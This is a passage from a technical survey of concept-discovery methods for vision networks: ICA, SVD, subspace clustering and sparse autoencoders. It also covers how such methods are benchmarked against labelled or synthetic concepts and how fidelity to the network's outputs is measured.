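The ICA lists are more coherent for mosques and killer whales, though this is less clear for zebras. In another test with 20 components, three breeds of terrier shared one dominant ICA component and three kinds of road vehicle shared another, while PCA spread each group over many components. Lu also measured how similar the classes were to each other and got the same results with PCA and ICA. This is expected, because ICA finds better axes by rotation, which preserves angles and adds no new information.

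These are a handful of examples judged by eye. Lu also checked the assumptions only partly. The theorem allows at most one underlying coefficient to be Gaussian, but the positive kurtosis of all 1,000 outputs shows only that at least one is non-Gaussian. His version of ICA also assumed that coefficients are mostly near zero and occasionally large. This suits rare concepts but not the example above, because a concept that is either present or absent has positive kurtosis only if it appears in less than about 21 per cent of the rows or more than about 79 per cent.

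More importantly, class outputs have no spatial positions. A component for "dog-ness" shows that the network gives related scores to related breeds, but not whether it represents ears or fur separately.

### How little is known about ICA inside vision networks

There is very little direct evidence on ICA in intermediate vision layers. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) comes close, but it applies ICA to image patches. For each neuron, it takes the 100 patches that excite the neuron most and finds the patterns that make them up, on the theory that one neuron can respond to several things. The resulting components describe the pixels in those patches rather than directions in the network's activation space.

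More systematic measurements come from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) kept only the largest components of each word's vector and tested how well they matched human ratings of word similarity. Averaged over six sets of ratings, the correlation with one component was 0.21 for ICA and 0.10 for PCA, and with ten components it was 0.39 for ICA and 0.27 for PCA. With 100 components the two methods were nearly equal (0.47 and 0.46), and with 300 both scored 0.48. ICA concentrated the same information in fewer components, which should make each one easier to interpret. But varimax, an older way of rotating PCA's directions, scored 0.19 with one component, so ICA's advantage over PCA may come from rotating towards a few large coefficients rather than from independence in particular.

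It would be fairly easy to run the same comparison on activation pixels from ResNet-50, with NMF included. Until someone does, the case for ICA in vision rests on its mathematics and on results from other kinds of data. Squires and Ravikumar say it is not commonly used to extract concepts. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) also searches for an interpretable set of axes without labels.

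### Singular vectors chosen for each class

PCA, NMF and ICA each use the same set of directions for every image, ordered or weighted by properties of the activations. In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also find one set for the whole layer, but then pick different directions for different classes.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table of activations as

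A = LΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular concept vectors, Σ lists how far the data extend along each one, and LΣ contains the coefficients. If we subtract the mean first, V contains the PCA directions. The formulas in the paper don't include this step, so the first direction probably points roughly towards the average activation.

Graziani and colleagues assume that concept vectors should be at right angles, to make concepts as separable as possible. The wheel and road vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are not at right angles, so SVD couldn't return both.

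They then rank the directions by their effect on a class score. They multiply each image's coefficient for a direction by the slope of the score along that direction, then average the products over images. Because the directions are perpendicular, the products for one image, summed over all directions, equal the dot product of its activation vector and the gradient.

For example, suppose a class has weights (3, −1) and the directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. An image with average activation (3, 1) has a score of 8, and each direction contributes 4. An image with average activation (1, 3) has a score of 0, with contributions of 4 and −4. Averaged over both images, the second direction gets a ranking value of zero, although it accounts for the whole difference between their scores. When there are several classes, the method also compares each direction's value for one class with its values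 for the others, which may catch some of these cases.

The experiments used a late layer of Inception-V3 and one in every hundred ImageNet training images, with activations averaged over positions. The top vector for "zebra" highlighted the striped coat, the one for "lionfish" the fins, and the one for "police van" tyres and lettering. In a test, 30 people saw four image regions from one concept and one from another, and picked the odd one out 88 per cent of the time. The test covered only the top concept from each of ten classes and included no competing method.

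Graziani and colleagues also covered the 20 per cent of pixels where a concept was strongest. Removing the top concept harmed predictions for about 400 of the 1,000 classes, and removing five harmed them for 962. However, five such regions could cover most of a photograph, so we'd need to compare these results with covering the same area at random.

The paper does compare the vectors with random directions for another use, finding odd images by their unusual coefficients. The network was right on 90 per cent of the flagged training images and 93 per cent of the rest. It was right on 92 per cent of the images flagged using random directions, so the discovered vectors did better by only two percentage points.

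### Giving each concept its own subspace

A single vector describes a varied concept poorly. For example, basketball shirts come in many colours, and PCA needs several vectors to cover them. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* instead treats a concept as a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions.

The method takes a random sample of activation pixels and tries to rebuild each one from a few of the others:

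xⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ xᵢ, with cⱼⱼ = 0

A pixel's activation vector can be written as a combination of a few others from the same subspace. For example, among the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3), the third is the second plus twice the first, and the fifth is three times the fourth. The first three lie in a plane and the last two on a line. K-means could easily separate the first two because they are at right angles, even though they lie in the same plane.

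SSCCD drops outliers and uses the size of the coefficients to measure similarity between pixels. It then groups the pixels by spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The user can preset the number of groups or let the algorithm estimate it. SSCCD then runs PCA on each group to find a separate basis, using a rule of thumb to set how many directions to keep. To locate a concept in a new image, it computes the angle between each activation pixel and the concept's subspace. In the example, the pixel (1, 1, 1) is 35 degrees from the plane and 55 degrees from the line.

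The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with five concepts in each experiment. For basketball photographs in VGG-16, the subspaces matched shirts, heads, the ball and the gym's floor or walls. PCA's maps were less coherent, and none picked out the ball. This comparison was by eye, and NMF would have been a stronger baseline than PCA. Subspaces also have an advantage because of their size, since adding a direction to a subspace can only bring pixels closer to it. They include negative multiples of their vectors too, so a pixel whose vector is the opposite of a shirt vector is also counted as a shirt.

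Vielhaben and colleagues generalized this idea into a framework called Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD). MCD accepts other clustering algorithms and adds a completeness relation, under which the concepts' contributions account for all of the network's output.

If the last layer is linear, the class score can be split into a contribution from each concept. With the plane and the line from the example, an activation pixel (2, 1, 3) has one part in the plane, (2, 1, 0), and one on the line, (0, 0, 3). If the class weights are (1, −1, 2), the plane contributes 1 and the line 6, for a full score of 7. As in ICE, the sum must also include a remainder for anything the concepts leave out.

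Like ICE's exact sum, completeness doesn't show that the pieces are the right ones. If the line pointed along (1, 0, 1) instead, the same pixel would split into (−1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 3), with contributions of −2 and 9. The split is unique only if no subspace contains a nonzero vector that is a sum of vectors from the others. This condition also limits the total number of dimensions to the number of channels.

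### Sparse autoencoders: more concepts than channels

A network may recognise more patterns than it has channels, so some dictionaries are "overcomplete", meaning they have more concept vectors than channels. The coefficients are then ambiguous unless something else restricts them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) restrict them by requiring that only a few concepts are active at once.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAEs as a form of dictionary learning. In the notation used here, an SAE turns an activation pixel x into coefficients u and then into a rebuilt pixel x̂:

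u = σ(Wᵀ(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Vu + b₀

The columns of V are the concept vectors, and training adjusts V, the encoder weights W and the constants b and b₀ to reduce ‖x − x̂‖². The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. One common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest. An SAE computes the coefficients of a new image in one step, whereas NMF has to search for them.

That single calculation can rebuild pixels poorly when concepts overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains a wheel vector (1, 0) and a tyre vector (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder uses the same vectors as its weights. The pixel (1, 0) then activates wheel at 1 and tyre at 0.8, so the rebuilt pixel is (1.64, 0.48), far from the original. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm, would choose wheel, subtract it and stop because nothing is left. Trained encoders can correct for some of this overlap, but Costa and colleagues argue that one-step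 encoders still tend to learn concept vectors that are nearly at right angles. Their main experiments, on images of handwritten digits, support this. An SAE based on matching pursuit learned a dictionary with more overlap, yet used less redundant vectors for each digit.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on DINOv2-B, a vision transformer with 768 channels. The dictionary has 32,000 concepts, about 42 per channel. Each activation pixel uses about eight of them, and the reconstruction accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variance. Fel and colleagues kept every concept vector within the range of real activations to make the results repeatable.

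Unlike a typical detector, one of the most useful of these concepts for many ImageNet classes was active everywhere except on the object. It disappeared when the researchers removed the object from the photograph. A heat map of such a concept would highlight the lawn around a rabbit, even though the concept's activity depends on the rabbit. The researchers interpret this as a form of "not here, but elsewhere", though they say it could also be evidence about the object spread over the surrounding positions.

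NMF can also produce an overcomplete dictionary if it is run separately for each class and the results are joined. CRAFT finds 25 concepts per class, so 82 classes are enough to exceed the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last stage, and 1,000 classes give 25,000 concepts. If an image is explained with only its own class's 25 concepts, the other 24,975 coefficients are zero. This sparsity comes from the class label rather than from a search for the best few concepts. The separate runs for "sheep" and "golf ball" could each produce a grass vector. If we rebuilt an image from the whole joined dictionary, many combinations would fit equally well, and we'd need a sparsity rule to choose between them.

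### Can a sparse dictionary recover the right concepts?

Favoring sparsity can also give the wrong decomposition. If a dictionary contains wheel (1, 0), road (0, 1) and "wheel on road" (0.71, 0.71), the pixel (1, 1) can be rebuilt from wheel and road together or from "wheel on road" alone. Minimizing the number of concepts gives the compound instead of its two parts.

Squires and Ravikumar give a condition that excludes such cases. The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest group of its vectors in which one is a linear combination of the others. If at most s concepts are active at once and the spark is greater than 2s, the concept vectors are unique apart from order and scale, given unlimited data that cover all combinations of active concepts. The three vectors above have a spark of 3, which is enough if one concept is active at a time but not if two are. In a layer with p channels,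 any p + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if s is at most p/2.

Eight active concepts in 768 channels are well within that limit, but the dictionary also needs a spark above 16. Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this, although one can check for it afterwards. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found pairs of concepts that point in almost exactly opposite directions, and exactly opposite vectors would have a spark of only 2. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery for that dictionary. Recovery may still have succeeded, because the SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so a vector and its opposite aren't interchangeable.

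A practical SAE may also be too small to hold every concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a smaller dictionary with suitable sparsity still approximately recovers the most common concepts, if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concepts. One requirement is that each concept in a pair sometimes occurs without the other. NMF needed a similar condition to separate wheel from road. The theory also covers hierarchies, in which a specific concept never occurs without a more general one.

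They tested it on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 concepts. In SAEs with around 4,000 concepts, about 70 per cent of the concepts had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched across SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15 per cent for PCA. But the tests used two models that turn text into vectors, so it is an open question whether vision networks behave the same way. Some evidence from vision suggests that a fixed set of single directions is the wrong model.

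### Concepts that fill a region

The orientation of a curve in an image can change smoothly through 360 degrees. If two channels represent it as (cos θ, sin θ), the activations form a circle. K-means would cut this circle into arcs and an SAE would cover it with several separate directions, but neither would show that these arcs or directions belong to the same circle.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) groups the vectors of a dictionary into blocks and lets only a few blocks be active at once. The coefficients in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The length of a block's coefficient vector measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which version is present. For example, if curves of different orientations form a circle, one block could span the plane of that circle, and the angle would give the orientation.

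SSCCD also looks for subspaces, but during discovery it assigns each activation pixel to only one of them. Blocks, by contrast, add together, so a pixel can contain both a curve and a colour. K-means and NMF differ in much the same way.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, while the best single match in a TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent. The method assumes that data is built this way, so the test shows that blocks work when that assumption is true.

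Curves in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, are a better test because researchers had already found neurons there that each detect a narrow range of curve orientations. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every orientation. Nearly 90 per cent of its variance came from three patterns that repeat once, twice and three times in a full turn. The paper concludes that the separate curve features found by SAEs are an artefact of the method. This is a convincing argument against treating each feature as a separate concept. However, the network's own neurons also divide the circle, so the division doesn't come only from SAEs.

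In DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. Blocks of two to four dimensions also described the activations in fewer bits than an SAE did, at the same accuracy. These results are evidence against one direction per concept being the natural choice for this network, although some concepts may well need only one, since three is an average.

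A block is also harder to label than a direction. One block in DINOv3 ranged from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. It could represent a single concept with two extremes, or two vegetables that the method grouped because they look alike. ACE's ocean clusters were ambiguous in the same way, and the geometry alone isn't enough to decide between the two interpretations.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that each activation pixel in DINOv2 is a sum of mixtures, for example one from a region of animals and another from a region of colours. Its evidence includes the opposite pairs and more overlap between the dictionary's concepts than chance would produce.

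### Does assuming independence split concepts?

SAE concepts in vision often have patchy heat maps, with holes inside an object or different concepts for neighbouring parts of the same surface. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) blame the assumption that neighbouring positions are independent, so that grass at one position doesn't make grass at the next more likely. ICA instead assumes that the amounts of two concepts are independent.

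Like DFF, an ordinary SAE ignores which positions are neighbours, so the training objective does not favour a solid region over scattered dots. Statistically, this corresponds to a prior that positions are unrelated. An SAE can still produce smooth maps despite this prior if the activations are smooth.

The proposed alternative, SPATIAL-SAE, divides each position's coefficients into two parts. One part, s, should resemble its neighbours, and the other, r, captures edges and small details. The training loss includes a penalty for differences between neighbours,

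Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between positions i and j. A second term encourages r to differ between neighbours.

On artificial data, SPATIAL-SAE recovered the known concepts better than a standard SAE in 96 per cent of comparisons on average. With the division into two parts held fixed, adding the neighbour penalty raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by up to 6.9 percentage points. This supports the claim that the assumption itself does some harm, at least when concepts form regions.

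The test on a trained network used DINOv2 and photographs with labelled regions. With the penalty, TopK SAEs improved from 57.5 to 65.4 on how well single concepts detected labelled classes, where a classifier trained on the labels scores 100. A measure of whether positions in the same region have similar coefficients rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The penalty directly rewards something close to this second measure, so the first gain is better evidence. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated the new concepts as easier to interpret, but the study had no human raters.

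The improvement came with worse reconstruction, mostly of fine detail, which Mencattini and colleagues argue doesn't contain concepts. But *Into the Rabbit Hull* found that the concepts most useful for outlining objects in DINOv2 were active only along the objects' borders, and a preference for smooth regions could lose that kind of detail. SPATIAL-SAE's second part is meant to preserve fine detail, so a good test of the method would be whether it still finds border concepts.

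## Tests against known and labelled concepts

Most papers on concept discovery show galleries of example images, which are weak evidence because researchers choose what goes into them. ACE finds up to 25 clusters per class, so a study of 100 classes has as many as 2,500 galleries to pick from. Almost any method will produce a few attractive ones among that many. If researchers know what the images contain before they search, they can also count the concepts a method misses.

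Researchers can test these methods on images built from separate parts, so that they know where each part is and which parts determine the class. However, such images are artificial, and a network trained on them may be much simpler than the networks people want to explain. Researchers can also use photographs in which people have labelled objects, parts or attributes. This allows tests on ordinary networks, but nobody knows in advance which of the labelled things a network relies on.

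### Letters on textured backgrounds

Posada-Moreno and colleagues built six datasets of artificial images to test ECLAD, their method for clustering the activations behind every image pixel. Each dataset has two classes of 200 images, and each image is 224 × 224 pixels. The images show letters and symbols, filled with a plain colour or a photographed texture, on a background. Every element has a mask that marks its pixels.

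| Dataset | What determines the class | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| AB | a cork-textured A or a green B | plus sign, background |
| ABplus | a foil-textured A or a green B | four other symbols, background |
| Big-Small | a blue B, 100 or 40 pixels high | plus sign, background |
| CO | a C or an O in the same foil texture | plus sign, background |
| colorGB | whether a letter (A or B) is blue or green | a second letter, always green and sometimes absent; plus sign; background |
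| isA | whether a blue letter is an A or one from B to H | background |

The distractors are balanced between the two classes, so they don't help a network tell the classes apart. The researchers trained five kinds of network (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG-16). They trained each kind with 20 random seeds because networks with the same design can learn different things from the same images. They also included two industrial datasets with pixel masks for the defects.

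The benchmark compared ECLAD with ACE and ConceptShap. ConceptShap learns a small set of directions that preserve enough information for the rest of the network to make its predictions. It then scores each direction by its Shapley value, the average difference it makes when added to various combinations of the others. ECLAD and ACE both use k-means, so comparing them mainly tests what k-means should cluster. The benchmark did not include PCA, NMF or ICA.

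### From masks to scores

The comparison requires a mask for every concept in every image. ECLAD produces these masks directly. For ACE, the researchers cut each image into segments and tested each segment for the concept. For ConceptShap, they enlarged the map of each direction to the size of the image and kept the values above the mean.

They then measured how far each concept c lies from each planted element p:

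d(p, c) = Σ (distance from each pixel of p to the nearest pixel of c) + Σ (distance from each pixel of c to the nearest pixel of p)

They averaged this distance over all images. Suppose an element fills pixels 1 to 3 of a row and a concept fills pixels 3 to 5. The distances from the element's pixels to the nearest concept pixel are 2, 1 and 0, and the distances from the concept's pixels to the nearest element pixel are 0, 1 and 2, which gives a total of 6. If the concept filled pixels 4 to 6 instead, the total would be 12, and for pixels 40 to 42 it would be 228. Intersection over union would be zero for both of these alternative positions. Distinguishing a near miss from a distant one is useful for convolutional networks because their responses can drift off-centre.

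Because the distances add up over pixels, errors on large elements count for more. In Big-Small, misplacing a mask by the same fraction of the letter's height produces a distance about 16 times as large for the 100-pixel B as for the 40-pixel B.

Each concept is paired with its nearest element. It counts as "aligned" if that element determines the class and the distance is below a threshold, and as "unaligned" otherwise. Two scores follow:

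representation correctness = −(mean distance of the aligned concepts)

importance correctness = (mean |I| of aligned concepts − mean |I| of unaligned concepts) / largest |I|

where I is the importance score that the method gives a concept. The ideal values are 0 and 1. For example, if two aligned concepts have importances of 1 and 0.6, and three unaligned ones have 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the importance correctness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

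Representation correctness does not penalize a method for the concepts it misses. A method that outlines the letter B almost perfectly but misses the A scores better than one that finds both with slightly blurred outlines.

### ECLAD, ACE and ConceptShap compared

For example, in one ResNet-34 trained on AB, ECLAD found the B, the A and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign an importance close to zero. ACE found the B and the plus sign but had no separate concept for the A, and several of its clusters contained random patches of background. ConceptShap found the B twice but neither the A nor the plus sign.

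Posada-Moreno and colleagues plotted the scores of all five architectures for AB, CO and an industrial leather dataset. ECLAD and ACE were comparable on representation correctness, and ConceptShap was consistently worse. ACE did better on elements with clear outlines, as in the leather images, while ECLAD did better on less distinct features, such as the stroke that turns a C into an O.

ECLAD's advantage was clearer on importance correctness. The paper claims in its list of main findings that ECLAD did best in all experiments, but in its discussion of the plots it claims this only for most combinations of dataset and network, which seems the safer claim.

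ACE's importance scores are probably low because TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it can rate a patch of background as highly as the B. But the benchmark also happens to suit ECLAD, because the distractors are balanced between the classes and ECLAD's importance score cancels effects that are the same in every class.

The set-up favoured ECLAD in other ways. The correct answers are pixel masks, which suits a method designed to locate concepts. ECLAD also clustered up to 200 images per class, enough to include every image in the synthetic datasets. ACE used only 20, fewer than the 50 in its original experiments.

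Some of the datasets can also penalise a correct answer. In CO, only the right-hand stroke distinguishes an O from a C, but the mask covers the whole letter. A concept that covered just this stroke would be enough to tell the letters apart, yet its distance from the mask would be above zero. In AB, the letters differ in both shape and filling, so even a perfect mask over the B doesn't show whether the network responds to its shape or to green.

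The benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence that clustering activations can recover parts that a network needs for a simple task. It is weaker evidence that ECLAD is the better method, especially because its developers designed the test.

### Objects and parts in photographs

Earlier tests of PCA and NMF measured how well a method located an object in photographs. Deep Descriptor Transforming, the PCA method, looks only for whole objects, whereas Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), the NMF method, also looks for parts.

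Collins and colleagues tested DFF on iCoseg, which contains 38 sets of photographs. Each set shows the same object on one occasion, and people have outlined the object in every photograph. The researchers chose five sets of 5 to 41 images each and added outlines of the objects' parts. To turn DFF's heat maps into masks, they kept roughly the top quarter of each concept's values across the whole set.

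The table shows the overlap with the whole object (intersection over union, in per cent) when DFF uses only one concept. The other methods were designed to outline an object that several images share.

| Method | Elephants | Taj Mahal | Pyramids | Gymnast | Statue of Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | 65 | 41 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| DFF with sharpened borders | 76 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 62 |
| matching of local gradients, without labels | 63 | 48 | 57 | 94 | 70 |
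| matching of regions, without labels | 75 | 89 | – | – | 92 |
| choice among proposed outlines, trained on labels | 43 | 91 | – | – | 94 |

With sharpened borders, DFF scored highest on elephants and pyramids but was far behind on the other three sets. The threshold may explain part of the gap. If a mask covers a quarter of all pixels and the object covers half, the overlap can't exceed 50 per cent even if the heat map is perfect. If the object covers a tenth, the limit is 40 per cent.

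For parts, Collins and colleagues linked a concept to every part that its mask covered by more than half, then measured its overlap with all of these parts combined. This scoring is generous because it uses the true outlines to choose what each concept has to match. With two concepts, for example, one matched the torso, back and head of the elephants together, so it can score well without separating any of the three.

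Collins and colleagues also claimed state-of-the-art results for 2018 at locating shared objects in larger and more varied collections. The usual measure is CorLoc, the share of photographs in which the predicted box overlaps the true box by more than half. CorLoc measures whether a method can find an object, but not whether its concepts correspond to parts. The vehicle-part tests of visual concepts, described earlier, are more informative about parts because they compared each cluster with individual labelled parts.

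### Sparse autoencoders and human annotations

A more recent study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), combined labelled photographs with edited copies. It trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, the second of which had learned to match images with captions. The photographs came from two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. Each photograph supplied one vector for the whole image, so the test doesn't cover where in an image a concept appears.

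For each attribute, the researchers looked for a dictionary concept that is active in the same images. They measured the match with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of images activating the concept that also have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that also activate the concept.

An SAE may split one attribute over several concepts, so they also grouped concepts, usually up to three at a time. They chose each new member for how well it matched the labelled images that the group still missed, and counted the group as active whenever any member was. Suppose six of ten birds have a striped breast. One concept is active for three of them, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Another is active for the other three and for one bird without stripes, which gives 0.60. Grouped together, the two concepts have an F1 of 0.92.

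Careful selection matters more as groups grow. For one type of SAE with 2,048 concepts on COCO, carefully selected groups of ten scored 0.40, while groups made by combining the ten best individual matches scored 0.16. The researchers subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights from each result, because a larger dictionary gives more matches by chance.

A concept can match a label for the wrong reason. One concept matched "sports ball", but its four strongest images all showed tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time. They gave a bird a spotted breast, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then calculated

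TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the change in the share of images in which the matching concepts are active. If the edits raise the share for "spotted breast" from 20 to 60 per cent and lower the share for "solid breast" from 70 to 40 per cent, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The scenes involve only removals, so their score has only the second term.

Klotz and colleagues first tested the measures on an untrained SAE and on random activations. The matching scores dropped clearly and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but the existing MonoSemanticity score changed little. It measures the similarity between images that strongly activate a concept, which is roughly how people judge a gallery. This is a good reason to distrust galleries, because even a dictionary that has learned nothing can score well on similarity.

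Larger dictionaries did not consistently give better concepts, in tests of sizes from 128 to 4,096. On the bird photographs with CLIP, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 concepts, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, matching scores levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 concepts, and TAPAScore declined at larger sizes for three of the four types of SAE. The declines were generally milder with DINOv2. With CLIP, all the SAEs matched the labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on the same labels, so their concepts captured only part of the information about the attributes.

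The edits also switched on or off concepts matched to attributes that should have stayed the same, in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, but the rate for birds seems considerable. However, random switching in both directions should mostly cancel out in TAPAScore. Some of the unwanted switching may come from faulty edits, because people rejected about 11 per cent of a sample of bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

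The comparison did not include k-means, PCA or NMF, so it can help someone choose among SAEs but doesn't show whether SAEs match human labels better than these older methods. Extending the test to k-means would be easy, since each image either belongs to a cluster or doesn't. PCA and NMF would need a threshold first, because many of their coefficients are small but not zero.

### Only the strongest activations

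Klotz and colleagues count a concept as active whenever its coefficient is above zero. This works for SAEs, which set most coefficients to zero, but the projection of an activation pixel onto an ordinary concept vector is rarely exactly zero. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), Goldberg, Stein and colleagues used labelled regions to study how large this projection must be to reliably indicate a concept.

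They compared activation pixels inside the labelled regions with those from images that lack the concept. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled materials and surfaces, the two sets of values overlapped heavily. Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the pixels inside a labelled region had a higher value than 98 per cent of the pixels from images without the concept.

They then tested several ways to decide whether an image contains a concept anywhere. The table shows F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that also accepts images.

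| Evidence used | COCO | OpenSurfaces | PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest position | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| mean over positions | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| vector for the whole image | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| random position | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| asking the model directly | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold so high that only 5 to 10 per cent of the activations inside the concept exceeded it. Goldberg and colleagues call these activations SuperActivators. Lower thresholds caused too many false alarms.

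The concept vectors in the table came from linear classifiers trained on labels. Goldberg and colleagues also tested vectors from k-means and SAEs, but not from PCA or NMF. They report that the advantage of the strongest activations held across vector types. With SAEs, though, the choice of threshold made little difference, probably because training had already removed most weak activations.

Their explanation involves attention, the operation by which each position in a transformer collects information from the others. In a simplified model, one attention step changes the concept's activation s at position i to

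s(i) + λ Σⱼ α(i, j) s(j)

The weights α(i, j) are proportional to exp(γ s(i) s(j)) and add up to 1 for each i, so positions where the concept is strong attend most to one another. Suppose eight positions have an activation of 0, one has 1 and one has 2, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. After one step, the values are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.39, and the gap between the second and the other eight grows from 1 to 1.27. Goldberg and colleagues prove that gaps near the top grow fastest as long as the attention-weighted activations are skewed towards high values. After many steps, the relative differences among the strongest activations disappear. This explanation doesn't extend to most convolutional networks, which lack attention, and the experiments covered only transformers.

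The number of patches may also contribute. If a transformer divides an image into 256 patches, and 2 per cent of activation pixels without the concept exceed a threshold, then an image without the concept contains about five false positives on average. A rule based on the strongest position therefore needs a very high threshold, even if attention has amplified nothing.

The result supports using the positions with the strongest activations to decide whether a concept is present, but weaker activations may help show how far it extends. It also supports Fong and Vedaldi's objection to showing only the strongest examples, because a concept vector can be much less reliable over the rest of the region it is meant to cover.

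### Real patterns without a label

All these tests depend on a list of labels or planted parts, but a network may use patterns that aren't on it. This is a problem for ECLAD's benchmark, where unannotated patterns count as unaligned and should have no importance. For example, if the letters had a faint seam where they were placed on the background, a network might learn to use the seam's shape. A method that found the seam away from the letter's mask and correctly called it important could then lose points. Posada-Moreno and colleagues try to prevent such shortcuts by balancing the images, but they can't be sure that a network has learned only what they intended.

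The labels for natural photographs may also describe different concepts from those the network uses. Klotz and colleagues matched a group of concepts to "orange upperparts" in birds, but three of the group's four strongest images lacked that label because the orange was on the birds' underparts. The group may represent orange plumage in general, a reasonable concept that is not on the list of labels. In another case, the images did show striped breasts, but some of the labels were wrong. Both problems lower the matching score without showing that the concept is meaningless.

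A match with a label is stronger evidence for a method than a missing match is against it, because the network may not represent the labelled concept at all. Linear classifiers can help check whether it does. If a classifier trained on the activations can detect striped breasts, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

Concepts that match no label need a different kind of test. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of them represent low-level patterns or backgrounds that the network uses. One could guess the pattern from a concept's images, edit it and check whether the concept and the prediction change. This would extend their test to patterns outside the list, but only to those that someone can guess and edit.

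## Measurements on trained networks: reconstruction, fidelity and stability

Some measurements need no labels, so they also apply to concepts outside any predefined list. Reconstruction error and fidelity measure how much changes when a method's concepts replace the original activations. Stability measures whether repeating the search finds the same concepts. All three use only numbers inside the network, so a method can score well with concepts that no person would recognise.

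### Reconstruction error and fidelity

The reconstruction error depends on the size of the activations, which differs between networks. To compare networks, researchers can divide one by the other:

relative error = ‖A − UVᵀ‖ / ‖A‖

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and rebuilding every activation as zero scores 1.

Predictions can change even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose a class has the weights (1, 10) and a method rebuilds the activation (10, 0.5) as (10, 0). The relative error is only 0.05, but the class score falls from 15 to 10. A large error can also leave a score unchanged. Rebuilding the same activation as (5, 0.5) gives a relative error of 0.5, but a class with the weights (0, 10) still scores 5.

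Fidelity measures the effect on the output directly. Zhang and colleagues compare the original network F with a version F̂ that receives the rebuilt activations at the chosen layer. They use two formulas:

agreement = (images for which F̂ and F predict the same class) / (all images)

score error = Σ |F(i) − F̂(i)| / Σ |F(i)|

If three images have class scores of 10, 8 and 2, and the rebuilt activations give 9, 8 and 4, the score error is 3/20 = 0.15. Agreement may still be perfect, because it depends only on whether the predicted class stays the same. But when two classes are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores can change the prediction.

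Neither formula tests individual concept vectors. A dictionary with one concept for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels has perfect fidelity and no reconstruction error, and so does any rotation of it. But Bau and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's channels at random eliminated most of the nameable ones.

### Five to fifty concepts per class

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other fine-tuned on the 200 bird species in CUB. They ran PCA, NMF and k-means on the activation pixels of the last stage, separately for each class, with 5 to 50 concepts in steps of 5. They fitted the concepts to training images and measured fidelity on other images. The evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing.

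PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, followed closely by NMF, and k-means had the worst. All three improved with more concepts, but the gap between PCA and NMF widened. Zhang and colleagues say NMF is at a disadvantage because it can't use negative numbers and has no constant term. PCA subtracts the mean activation and adds it back afterwards, which effectively gives it one extra vector. An extra vector should matter less as the number of concepts grows, so the widening gap probably comes from NMF's restriction to non-negative numbers, or from NMF getting stuck in worse local minima.

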